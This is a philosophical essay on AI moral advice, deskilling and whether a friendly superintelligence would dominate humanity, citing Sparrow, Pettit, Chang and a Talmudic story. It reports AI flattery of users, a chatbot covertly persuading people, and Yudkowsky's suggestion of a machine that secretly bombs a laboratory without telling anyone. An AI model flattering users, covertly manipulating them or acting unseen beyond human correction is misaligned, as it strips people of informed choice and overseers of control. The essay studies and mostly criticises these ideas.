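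In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor compares today's AI to a mirror because it learns from records of what people have said and done and reflects the patterns back. She fears that people who look to it for guidance will repeat their past instead of imagining something better. This is a fair worry about systems trained on human writing, but a superintelligence might work out moral ideas that nobody has had before. If so, the objection would be that people had stopped having such ideas themselves.

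In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing the right traits. For example, a hospital's nurses might be as compassionate as ever, but if an AI made all the treatment decisions, the hospital might no longer have any meeting at which their objections counted. Practising moral judgment at home wouldn't solve that problem.

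People often lose skills without becoming worse people. Few drivers can steer by the stars now that they have satellite navigation, for example. Critics of handing moral judgment to an AI have to explain why moral skill is different, especially if the AI never breaks down. Howell answers that a virtue includes caring about what the skill is for. The tennis player Serena Williams reportedly preferred shopping to tennis and was no less skilled for it, but someone who would rather shop than save a drowning child isn't virtuous, however good she is at rescues.

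This is a good reason to think moral judgment matters even when a machine could replace it. It also suggests a limit to the deskilling. Nadia can ask an AI what to say to her father, but she still has to sit by the bed, notice when he has heard enough and hold his hand. She can't hand over most of that, because her father wants it from her. So even with a perfect adviser, people would keep practising some virtues, though they might get much less practice at deciding what is fair between strangers.

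### What the experiments have measured

Researchers have mostly measured how people rate AI advice and whether they follow it, which is much easier than measuring virtue. The ratings are high. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants had to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another person or nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Participants rated the AI as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, by more than nine-tenths of a standard deviation on each measure, a large difference. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants in all, in which experts ranked AI advice on well-being above the most popular answers from Reddit.

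Participants may partly have been rewarding flattery, so their ratings don't show that the AI is wise. In the donation experiment, the AI endorsed what the user was already doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and participants thought advisers who agreed with them were less manipulative.

The advice also had no detectable effect on what people gave. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount to a user, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. So in this experiment the model adapted its advice to the users. A model that always gave its honest opinion might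 change people's behaviour more, for better or worse.

A chatbot instructed to persuade can change people's moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, mostly of student age, to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Each participant then discussed four cases with a chatbot that secretly argued against their rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

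| Direction of persuasion | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Towards more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice the attempt to influence them. But the persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation. The comparison conversations alone can't rule it out, since their ratings started near the middle on average and had little room to drift. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts was also inconsistent.

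In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading an AI's counterarguments. A person who changes her mind because she has heard a good argument is doing what Hills recommends, even if it looks like deference. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the badly justified advice, so at least some users pay attention to the reasons and not just the verdict. However, a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues, which Maier and colleagues cite, found that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI.

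People also say they act on AI advice in their own lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests that many people will try a chatbot's advice on almost any subject. The personal advice made no lasting difference to well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Following advice about sleep or a job application doesn't mean surrendering one's conscience, though relationship advice often involves moral questions.

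The best evidence on how often people hand over moral judgment comes from real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to grade how far users delegated value judgments in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. At the bottom of the scale, the AI helps people clarify their own values. In the middle, users regularly treat it as the judge of right and wrong. At the top, they say things like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

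Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations reached the top grade, so a service that handles 100 million conversations would have at least 10,000 such conversations a day. In conversations that reached at least the middle grade, users typically asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and they seldom argued with the answer. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations in which they risked losing touch with the facts or their own values. A company that trains its AI to please users may therefore end up encouraging them to delegate moral judgment to the AI.

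Sharma and colleagues hold that an AI that replaces a user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. They found no confirmed case of someone making a moral judgment that conflicted with their own values. But they could detect such a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone who had fully absorbed the AI's values would have no reason to do so.

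None of these studies tested whether people became worse at judging without help. Testing that would require comparing the unaided judgment of heavy users and non-users over many years, while allowing for the possibility that people with poor judgment ask for more advice. The participants were also mostly adults who had formed their characters before they used a chatbot. A child who had consulted one since she could talk might turn out quite differently, perhaps for the better, since few children have an adult who will patiently answer every "why".

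A whole culture is even harder to study. Someone who relies too much on AI today still has friends who will tell her she is wrong. If her friends, teachers and journalists all consulted the same adviser, nobody would be left to notice that everyone's judgment had changed, and researchers would have no comparison group.

### Advisers that leave the judging to people

Some philosophers think AI could strengthen moral judgment if it played a more modest role. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would work from the user's own principles. They modelled it on the "ideal observer", a philosophical idea of someone fully informed and impartial. The advisor would gather the relevant facts, point out inconsistencies and recommend what the user's principles supported. Someone who cared about animal suffering but had no time to investigate farms could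 ask it what to buy.

This adviser leaves the standard to the user, and much of its help is factual, which Howell would not mind. But it still does the weighing. A busy user might just read the recommendation, and her principles might never improve if the machine kept applying the ones she had at twenty. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers therefore suggested a Socratic assistant in 2020, which would question users instead of giving them verdicts. It might ask Nadia whether she would want to know in her father's place, and whether she is trying to protect him or herself, but she would have to reach the answer on her own. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues for AI that helps people learn and keeps them in control of their judgments. Its premise is that modern life presents too many questions for people to manage without AI help.

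The Socratic design is the best available answer to the fear of deskilling, because it gives people more practice. But Nadia may still reach the wrong answer, and Enoch would ask why the machine let her. A superintelligence could also lead her to almost any conclusion by choosing its questions, much as Socrates's companions in Plato's dialogues often end up agreeing to whatever he suggests. She would feel that she had decided for herself even if she hadn't. And since users seem to like being told what to do, a company that offered only questions might lose customers to one that offered answers.

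### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks no adviser could get some choices right on our behalf. A woman might, for example, want to be both a nun and a mother. Neither life is better for her, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, any small improvement to one, such as a nicer convent garden, would settle the matter, and it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par" and thinks people become who they are partly by committing to one of them.

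If Chang is right, a superintelligence would be no better placed to decide than the woman herself, since there is no correct answer to discover. This makes Chang's argument stronger than the usual complaint about moral testimony, which has to explain why someone should turn down a correct answer. But it covers fewer cases, because a painful question, such as whether to tell a dying man about his shop, may still have a right answer.

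Joe Edelman co-leads the Meaning Alignment Institute, which researches how to align AI with what people value. He uses Chang's work to make alignment look more achievable. In Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem* (December 2025), he says that developers should train AI to answer "I don't know" in some cases. He argues that this counts as alignment, because an AI that can tell which choices are hard has already learned something about morality. When Samuel asked whether such an AI would say nothing about the most important questions, Chang agreed that it probably would "systematically fall silent" on them and hand them back to humans, and said "that's what we want." She thought that if machines made most of our decisions, our skills and our sensitivity to what matters would "atrophy". Edelman shares some of her concern, and says that an AI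 that figured everything out for us would rob us of the meaning of life.

CEV would also leave some matters open, but only where people's wishes conflict or are muddled. Chang's hard choices can arise even for a single person who knows exactly what she values.

Edelman is right that recognising a hard choice takes moral knowledge. But letting an AI sort hard choices from easy ones also gives it a good deal of power, because it then decides which questions people get to answer. If it wrongly classed the choice between convent and family as easy, it would decide for the woman, and she might never learn that the choice should have been hers.

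Handing back only the hard choices would not prevent atrophy either. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots, which do the routine flying but may return control to the pilot when something goes wrong. Pilots who rarely fly by hand get little practice for these moments, when they most need it. A woman who had let an AI settle every ordinary question of fairness, honesty and loyalty since childhood would be badly prepared to choose between two whole lives. Designers who want people to be capable of hard choices would have to leave them many easier ones too. People will get some of these wrong, and others will sometimes suffer for mistakes the AI could have prevented.

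## Robert Sparrow's argument that a friendly AI would still be our master

In a 2023 paper, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people who live alongside a superintelligence are unfree however well it treats them, because they could not stop it from treating them differently. Virtue ethicists worry about what people would become if a machine did their moral thinking for them, but Sparrow's objection would hold even if everyone stayed wise and good.

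Sparrow started from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky said that once computers took control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who take this prospect seriously conclude that we should make the machines kind, but Sparrow replied that people would still be pets even if the machines were kind.

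Not everyone objects to having an AI master. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that "we want to be the family pet". Luck uses an analogy with flying to explain why the disagreement matters. People board planes because the best case is a safe arrival, which makes a small risk of a crash worth taking. If the best case were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few terrible days, they could refuse to board without knowing the odds of a crash. Likewise, if life as a pet is bad, people could reject superintelligence without knowing the odds of catastrophe, provided that going without it isn't worse.

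### Freedom as having no master

Sparrow took his account of freedom from Philip Pettit, a Princeton philosopher and a leading figure in the revival of the "republican" theory of freedom. The name refers to the Roman republic, where Romans contrasted the free citizen with the slave, who depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. A slave with an indulgent master might do as he liked, but only with his master's permission.

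Negative liberty, the more familiar view of freedom, means that you are free if nobody stops you. Isaiah Berlin compared this to having open doors in front of you. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if he leaves them all open, you can walk through only because he lets you, so Pettit argues that freedom also requires that there be no doorkeeper.

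In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary in this sense, even if it isn't cruel or random, when the powerful party can interfere or not as it pleases and nothing forces it to respect the interests of the people affected as they see them. A democracy's laws interfere with people constantly, but citizens can contest them in the courts, in the press and at elections, so the laws need not dominate anyone.

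In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that being under another's power is a serious complaint only when that power extends to basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. Roughly, he considers people adequately protected if they pass the "eyeball test", meaning they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife Nora. Even if he wished her only good, she would be free to act only as long as his goodwill lasted.

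### The argument step by step

Sparrow's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence could interfere with almost anything people chose to do, and they could not stop it.
2. Making it friendly changes what it wants to do, but not what it could do.
3. Anyone who can interfere with your choices, when you have no control over whether they do, dominates you even if they never use the power.
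4. People who live under domination are unfree.
5. So people who lived with a friendly superintelligence would be unfree.
6. Freedom matters enough to give us a strong reason not to create one.

Sparrow took the first step of his argument from the Friendly AI writers he was criticising, who stress that a superintelligence could outwit any attempt to contain it. They can't easily deny this, because it is much of their reason for working to give such a machine friendly motives. Sparrow had no firm opinion on whether anyone would build one, and argued only about what would follow if someone did.

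### The benevolent ruler and the obedient executive

Sparrow argued that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power used for our benefit is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it. Suppose Ines wants to sail alone across the Atlantic. A friendly AI could stop her, but it interferes only when this is in people's interests, and it lets her go because it judges that the voyage will do her good. On Sparrow's view she still isn't free, because she couldn't have resisted if the AI had decided to stop her. Jonas, who was willing to consider a benevolent tyranny, would have been giving up this freedom for safety.

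Ines may be delighted with the arrangement. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty*, a 2012 article on Pettit's theory, poses a dilemma for Pettit. One option is to concede that domination doesn't limit your freedom if you regard it as consistent with your own best interests. Pettit has a reason not to concede this. Berlin pointed out that if freedom depended on what you happened to want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. By the same reasoning, Ines would still have a master even if welcoming one made her happier.

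The second possible reply is that the AI would act as an executive. People would decide what they want, and it would find the best way to do it. Sparrow saw some merit in this, since AI is often just a tool. But he held that power must be "hostage to reason", meaning that a government must both listen to its citizens and give way if they remain unconvinced. If it refuses, their last resort is to overthrow it. A superintelligence might listen better than any government in history, but people could not force it to give way.

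This is a problem for coherent extrapolated volition, because the AI itself would work out whether people wanted it to continue. Once the programmers had given up the off switch, people who thought the AI had misjudged their wishes could not overrule it.

### A machine that cannot want to interfere

The third way out is a guarantee that the AI will never want to harm us. Sparrow admitted that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He first answered that the machine could still harm us if it wanted to, and that this is enough for domination. But he then granted that human freedom would survive if the AI *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to.

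Sparrow had three doubts about a friendly AI. It might not count as an agent if its desires had fixed limits. People probably couldn't impose those limits on a superintelligence. And fixing its motives would also fix its idea of what is good for us, which might come to differ from ours. The second and third doubts are predictions that alignment will fail, so they don't apply if we assume it succeeds.

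The doubt that an AI with fixed desires would be an agent is weak. Luck points out that most people cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents. The doubt may even undermine the claim that a friendly AI would be our master. A mountain can bury a village, but it isn't the villagers' master, because it has no will. If fixed desires made the AI more like a mountain, it might be dangerous, but it would not be our master.

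The argument depends on the claim that the machine could interfere if it wanted to, even if it is incapable of wanting to. It would have the means to interfere, but Pettit defines domination as the power to interfere *at will*, and his work gives some support to both sides. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, require protection that would hold even if the powerful party's preferences changed, and they don't count self-restraint as outside control. This suggests that the AI dominates us. But Pettit also writes that an agent's ability to interfere can vary with how "psychologically congenial" it finds intrusion. An agent that found intrusion psychologically impossible would then seem to lack that ability.

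The philosopher Matthew Kramer describes a similar case. A giant could subdue everyone in her village, but she loathes interfering with people and goes to live in the hills to avoid them. Kramer thinks it odd to call the villagers unfree. They would have some reason to please her if her dislike of interfering were only a mood. But if it could never change, flattering her would gain them nothing, and they could build a dam or insult her without worrying about how she would react.

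Sparrow thought that people would fail the eyeball test with a superintelligence, because they would try to please it as cats and dogs please us to get fed. The comparison fits a machine that might stop being kind, but people would have no reason to grovel to one that could never turn on them. They would still be far less intelligent than the machine, but the test concerns power to interfere, and Pettit allows free people to be unequal in other ways.

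The guarantee would have to cover more than harm, because even a machine that can't want to hurt Ines could keep her ashore for her own good. For her to be free, the machine would have to be unable to override people's decisions about how to live, and people would have to be able to change the rules that bind it.

It also matters who could change these limits. If only the designers could, everyone else would depend on their goodwill. If nobody could, later generations would live under rules they had no way to contest, which was Lewis's objection to the conditioners. If everyone could, through a fair procedure, a republican would have little to object to, but a machine that had to accept their decisions would no longer be sovereign. Sparrow's argument is therefore strong against a benevolent sovereign but much weaker against a machine that cannot overrule us.

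### Whether the argument also counts against God

Luck tests the argument by putting God in the machine's place. He assumes only that God has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the friendly AI. Even if God never intervened, he could interfere with us, we could not overthrow him, and we could hardly look him in the eye as equals. If Sparrow is right, we should hope that God does not exist, so anyone who hopes that God does exist has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

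Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free, and compares two futures to show why. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. In the first future the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second it can, and stops the attack. Luck judges the second future better and concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, the most we can have while a good agent can still step in when that would be right. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing parents' power to dominate their children would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

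The aliens are a good reason to limit what humanity can do, but they don't show that humanity needs a master. Republicans never wanted to protect a freedom to attack others. Pettit counts something as a basic liberty only if everyone can exercise it at the same time, and conquest fails that condition. A machine that could only block attacks would not interfere with people's basic liberties. Luck's optimal freedom permits the machine to do much more, and he ends by saying that he isn't particularly confident a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have that permission.

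Sparrow could accept the conclusion about God, as some atheists would. He could also point out that nobody has to decide whether to create God. The builders of a superintelligence would be choosing a master for eight billion other people, and someone who would gladly serve God might still object to a neighbour choosing their master. But this second reply concerns only the making of the machine, so it wouldn't answer Luck's challenge in the case of a benevolent superintelligence that humans hadn't made.

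### Whether it also counts against the state

Pettit admits that a state strong enough to protect its citizens from one another is probably strong enough to dominate them. He thinks citizens can prevent this if they jointly control the state. He says they have to remove or restrain the state's power to keep people inside its borders, to single out individuals for bad treatment, and to impose whatever general laws it likes. Constitutions, independent courts, elections and protest all help.

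Pettit also proposes a "tough-luck test" for such a system. If the government decides to build a prison behind your house, you should have good reason to think that this was bad luck and didn't require a hostile official. Pettit uses the test to judge whether citizens have enough control. Under a sovereign AI they would have none, although a friendly AI might do better on the test than any government because it would bear nobody ill will.

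The philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that if the people together can control the state, they can also gang up on any one of their number, so nobody is ever free. Lovett and Pettit answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours are strong enough to overpower her. But even if two of them wanted to, neither would know that the other did, and they would have no plan, so they don't yet have the power to attack her. She is at risk because they might acquire that power, but they don't dominate her.

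This reply doesn't apply to a superintelligence, which could act without anyone's agreement. Governments need soldiers, clerks and judges to carry out their orders, but these people sometimes refuse. Sparrow's argument therefore condemns only those strong states whose citizens have lost control of them, and republicans have always condemned such states.

Sparrow left out that rejecting a friendly AI could leave people under other masters. Good laws free people from such masters, as a divorce law might have freed Nora, and a friendly AI could do the same for people facing violent husbands, bullying employers or invading armies. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, so the world might contain less of it under one friendly AI than under millions of unkind people. A republican can reply that people sometimes escape a husband or an employer but could never escape the AI, though a woman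 whose husband beats her might still reasonably choose the AI.

### Ants and their human guardians

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* also depicts benevolent superiors. It presents seven short fictional memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow aligned with their wishes. In the first, the humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but they never think to study disease, and many colonies die of one. In another, humans fill the galaxy with laboratories to keep the ants safe, while the ants stay on Earth in unaltered ant hills and don't know what a planet is.

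Conitzer asks whether the ants' concepts could guide creatures so far above them. He makes no argument about freedom, but his memoirs show a difficulty for Pettit's demand that people be able to contest power. In the last one, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to establish what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop quickly. The members argue about this in good faith, but no ant can join in. Giving the ants a veto wouldn't help much, since they couldn't understand what they were vetoing.

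In another memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. A superintelligence limited to actions that people could follow and challenge might similarly have to withhold some cures.

People are better placed than ants, however, because they can ask questions and understand much of the answers. A patient who doesn't understand a drug's chemistry can still refuse it because she dislikes its side effects. People could contest many of a machine's aims in the same way, even if they didn't understand its methods.

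### From domination to a halt

Sparrow concluded that concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. Later calls for a prohibition have also demanded a halt. He wanted people to treat such research like the development of chemical or biological weapons. He allowed that in some circumstances we should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets, but said we should see this as a threat rather than a promise. He also suspected that writers on Friendly AI overlook domination partly because much of the work is funded by technology companies and their founders, who already hold great power over their users. The funding might explain why these writers overlook domination, but it isn't evidence about whether a friendly AI would dominate anyone.

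Sparrow's conclusion is most convincing for a sovereign AI. If the AI obeyed its owners instead, other people would have reason to worry about the owners. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose views Pettit discusses, thinks the deeper wrong is subordination to a superior, and that only a human being can be one's superior in that sense. On this view, a machine that nobody controlled might subordinate no one, but if a company controlled it, the company's directors could become everyone else's superiors. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary power, even without superintelligence.

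Rost (2026) observes in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Rost lists six necessary conditions for superintelligent authority, including non-domination, accountability and corrigibility (people's ability to correct the system). On Sparrow's view, a superintelligence that people could not overrule would fail the non-domination condition, whatever else it did well. If its builders had created it without everyone else's agreement, they too would have exercised uncontrolled power.

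## The Talmudic argument against obeying a superior voice

Sparrow thought people would be unfree under a friendly superintelligence because they could not overrule it. In one of the best-known stories in the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, a group of rabbis overrules God, and God is pleased. In her Vox article *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem*, Sigal Samuel used the story to ask whether people should let a machine decide for them even if it knows better. She put the question to Yudkowsky and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI.

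### The oven of Akhnai

The story, on page 59b of the tractate Bava Metzia, begins with an earthenware oven that someone has cut into rings, with sand between them. Under the purity laws, a complete vessel can become ritually impure. Rabbi Eliezer says the oven no longer counts as a complete vessel. The other sages say it still counts, because it works as an oven.

In Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai*, Eliezer offers every argument he can think of and convinces nobody. He then calls for miracles, and a carob tree moves a hundred cubits, a stream runs backwards, and the walls of the study hall begin to fall. The sages reply that trees and streams prove nothing about the law, and Rabbi Joshua tells the walls not to interfere. Finally a voice from heaven declares that Eliezer is right, on this and every other question. Joshua stands and quotes Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven."

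A later rabbi, Jeremiah, explains what Joshua meant. God had already given the law at Sinai, and the law tells judges to follow the majority, so they need not listen to a heavenly voice. Years later, the prophet Elijah reports that God smiled and said, "My children have triumphed over Me."

Nobody in the story suggests that God has made a mistake. Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century rabbi quoted in Sefaria's *Lo BaShamayim Hi*, held that the sages knew their ruling contradicted the truth. He thought they were still right to make it, because their own reasoning led them to impurity and God had given the final decision to the sages of each generation. On his reading, someone can be right about a question and still have no authority to settle it.

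The voice also gives a verdict without reasons, which is what Hills calls "pure" testimony. The rabbis heard Eliezer's arguments, and he would have won if he had persuaded a majority. By the same rule, a superintelligence could argue its case but could not settle a dispute by announcing the answer. Some rabbis make a similar distinction for today's AI. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* reports that Netanel Wiederblank, who teaches at Yeshiva University, said AI should not resolve rabbinic debates, and that the rabbi and philosopher Zohar Atkins would like a "Talmudic AI" that offers people counter-arguments.

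Ng counts independence from God as part of hubris, so the sages might look guilty of it themselves. They could answer that God had given them the job. A critic who uses the story against superintelligence therefore accuses its builders, unusually, of giving away a role that belongs to human beings, whereas Ng accuses them of taking one that belongs to God.

### What Yudkowsky and Bengio said

Yudkowsky grew up in the Orthodox Jewish world and remembered the story perfectly. He told Samuel that aligning a superintelligence is an engineering problem that can be solved in principle, though nobody yet knows how. He would first make some people more intelligent so that they could find a better way to build AI. When Samuel asked what would happen if enough very clever and very good people then tried, Yudkowsky said, "Probably we all live happily ever after." Their task would be to build coherent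 extrapolated volition (CEV).

He thinks people should build such a machine once they can do it safely, because they will need it to settle other solar systems before the sun dies. The sun has billions of years left, so this is no reason to hurry.

When Samuel asked whether he would let the machine make a decision as grave as dropping a bomb, he said he was "broadly okay with it" if "80 percent of humanity would be 80 percent coherent" about what they would want if they knew everything it knew. In his view, if the machine worked out that most people would want a certain laboratory in North Korea blown up, it should do so, perhaps without telling anyone. He suggested that the ethical course might be for it to act as "the silent divine intervention", so that nobody has to choose whether to listen to a voice that knows better.

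This would avoid the scene in the study hall, because people cannot disobey a voice they never hear. But the sages could refuse the voice because they heard it, whereas people who never learned who had bombed the laboratory could not ask for the evidence, object to the decision or discover that the machine had picked the wrong building. The suggestion also fits badly with Yudkowsky's own 2009 wish for a world without "meddling gods".

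Bengio agreed with Rabbi Joshua. Even a godlike intelligence, he said, "should not be the one deciding for us what we want." He argued that human values come from emotion, empathy and compassion as well as reason, and said, "It is not an external truth. It is our truth." When Samuel asked about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), he replied, "I'm not willing to let go of that sovereignty."

Bengio's point about sovereignty counts against CEV, but his point about emotion has little force, because CEV would also take its values from people, including their feelings. Suppose a pollster could predict every vote perfectly, and a government cancelled the election and used the forecast. The same party would win, but nobody would have voted. Citizens would also lose the campaign, during which some might have changed their minds, and they would have no way to check the pollster's work. Bengio did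 not say how much he would give up to keep this sovereignty, for example if the machine's decisions would save millions of lives.

Samuel shares Chang and Edelman's worry about lost agency. She also cites polling by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, in which 64% of Americans either rejected superintelligence outright or wanted developers to hold off until someone had shown that it was safe and that people could control it. The figure is weak evidence that people reject machine rule as such, because it combines those who would never allow superintelligence with those waiting for proof of safety.

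### The people outside an 80% rule

In a world of eight billion people, 80% is 6.4 billion. The machine could act against the wishes of the other 1.6 billion, which is more people than live in India.

The number could be larger, depending on what "80 percent coherent" means. If it means that each of the 6.4 billion would end up in favour in 80% of the ways their thinking might develop, the expected number in favour is 0.8 × 6.4 billion = 5.12 billion. Up to 2.88 billion people might then be undecided or opposed.

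North Korea has about 26 million people, roughly 0.3% of humanity, so even if all of them opposed the bombing, it would make almost no difference to the total. The 2004 version of CEV would have given them more protection, because it ruled out action against strong opposition. Yudkowsky did not mention that condition in the part of the interview that Samuel reports.

Samuel fears a "tyranny of the majority". In any single decision, an 80% rule can override up to 1.6 billion people, while ordinary majority voting can override almost four billion. Who loses over many decisions matters more. If each decision divided people at random, about 89% of them would lose at least once in ten decisions (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but most would win far more often than they lost. People accept defeat in democracies partly because they expect to win some other time. If the same 1.6 billion lost all ten decisions, perhaps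 because they shared a religion, they would not have that reason to accept the system. Democracies try to protect people in this position with constitutional rights, and some of them can emigrate, which nobody could do under a singleton.

A higher threshold would help them. At 95%, no more than 400 million people could be overridden, but any slightly larger group could stop the machine from preventing a massacre. Even with CEV's lower bar for stopping things, raising the threshold protects some people from the machine's actions but leaves others exposed to harms it could have prevented.

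### A machine that keeps its distance

Samuel suggests that a powerful AI should perhaps hold back, as God does in the work of the English philosopher of religion John Hick (1922–2012). She calls this "epistemic distance", but Hick used that term for a point about knowledge. He had a separate argument, about *soul-making*, for why God allows hardship.

*Soul‑making and social progress* (Hemmingsen, 2019) explains John Hick's ideas of epistemic distance and soul-making. Epistemic distance means that God left the world ambiguous enough for people to live as if he didn't exist. Hick thought that someone created directly in God's presence would be overwhelmed and could not freely come to know and love him. Soul-making explains why the world is also dangerous. Hick held that virtues people earn by facing temptation and hardship are worth more than the same virtues built in from the start. The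 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)* quotes him as saying that people are less like pets, whose lives should be as agreeable as possible, than like children who have to grow up.

In his 1963 book *Philosophy of Religion*, in a passage reprinted as *Extract 1* (2012), Hick imagined a world in which nobody could come to harm. A murderer's knife turns to paper, a falling climber floats to the ground, and a robbed bank refills with money. Nobody needs courage or has any occasion for kindness. There is no science either, because the laws of nature keep changing to protect people. A sovereign AI might be able to produce something close to this world.

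The two ideas lead to different designs. Yudkowsky's silent machine would keep its distance in Hick's sense, since nobody would know what it had done, but it would still remove the dangers. A machine that everyone knew about but hardly ever acted would leave most of the dangers in place. Complete epistemic distance is probably impossible for an AI, because people would remember building it unless it deceived them. Interfluidity's *Alignment is the problem of God's love* imagines an AI that hides its existence and lets people keep an illusion of free will, and asks whether they should call it aligned or "a wicked deceiver".

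The more practical design is a machine that rarely intervenes. It might prevent nuclear war and engineered plagues but leave people to run their own hospitals, courts and families. They would keep many of the necessities that Jonas thought gave life its dignity.

### The problem of evil

The makers of a machine that declines to intervene would have to explain why a good and powerful being would let terrible things happen, a question that has troubled religious believers for centuries. Nearly five million children under five die every year, many from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. The makers would need a very good reason for building a machine that could save these children but didn't.

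Soul-making is a poor justification for suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* points out that a baby who dies of an infection has no chance to grow in character. The philosopher Richard Swinburne replies that such victims benefit by being useful, since their suffering lets other people respond well. Critics answer that a loving God would allow suffering only if it were good for the person who suffers. People would be outraged if a hospital withheld antibiotics from a child so that the nurses could learn compassion.

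Free will isn't a good enough reason to allow harm either. God could let a man decide to attack someone and then make him faint before he reached his victim. The man would have made his choice, and nobody would get hurt. Some philosophers reply that this would disturb the stability of natural laws, but a machine could call the police without disturbing those laws.

Believers can also hope that heaven will make up for suffering, though compensation does not justify letting it happen. The machine's makers have no heaven to offer, but their defense is easier in one respect because the machine didn't create cancer or earthquakes. It would be more like a bystander who watches a child drown, whom few people would call good even though he isn't a murderer.

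Hemmingsen argues that Hick's view commits him to opposing social progress. If people need suffering to become virtuous, then a society able to abolish crime and disease should not abolish them completely. If people could become just as virtuous with less suffering, God should have given them a better world from the start. The second objection doesn't affect an AI designer, who doesn't have to defend the world as it is. But someone would still have to choose which diseases the machine left uncured and explain that choice to the patients. Hick said that his preference for earned virtue was a basic value judgment that nobody could establish by argument, which would give a dying patient little reason to accept the choice.

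A better design might be a machine that acts only when people ask, so a mother could request a cure and get it. This would do little to address Hick's concern, since people would probably ask the machine to remove most of their hardships, but it would preserve what Joshua defended, because people would still decide. The head of the insurer Lemonade makes a similar distinction in The Jerusalem Post, where he reads the oven story as compatible with better medical tools but not with handing over self-government and moral judgment.

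If the machine waited to be asked before helping, the problem of evil would be smaller but would remain. Some victims can't ask, and others live under people who would forbid the help. If the machine needed a government's permission to act, it would do nothing for the inmates of that government's prison camps.

### How far the analogy holds

The sages disagree about a law, not a fact. Both sides know where the cuts and the sand are. *Bava Metzia 59a-b* (Steinsaltz Center, 2016) explains that they differ over whether the oven still has the status of an oven. *The Coiled Serpent of Argument* (Luban, 2004) compares them to appeal court judges. A verse from Deuteronomy would have been a foolish reply to a factual warning, such as that the oven was about to set the house on fire.

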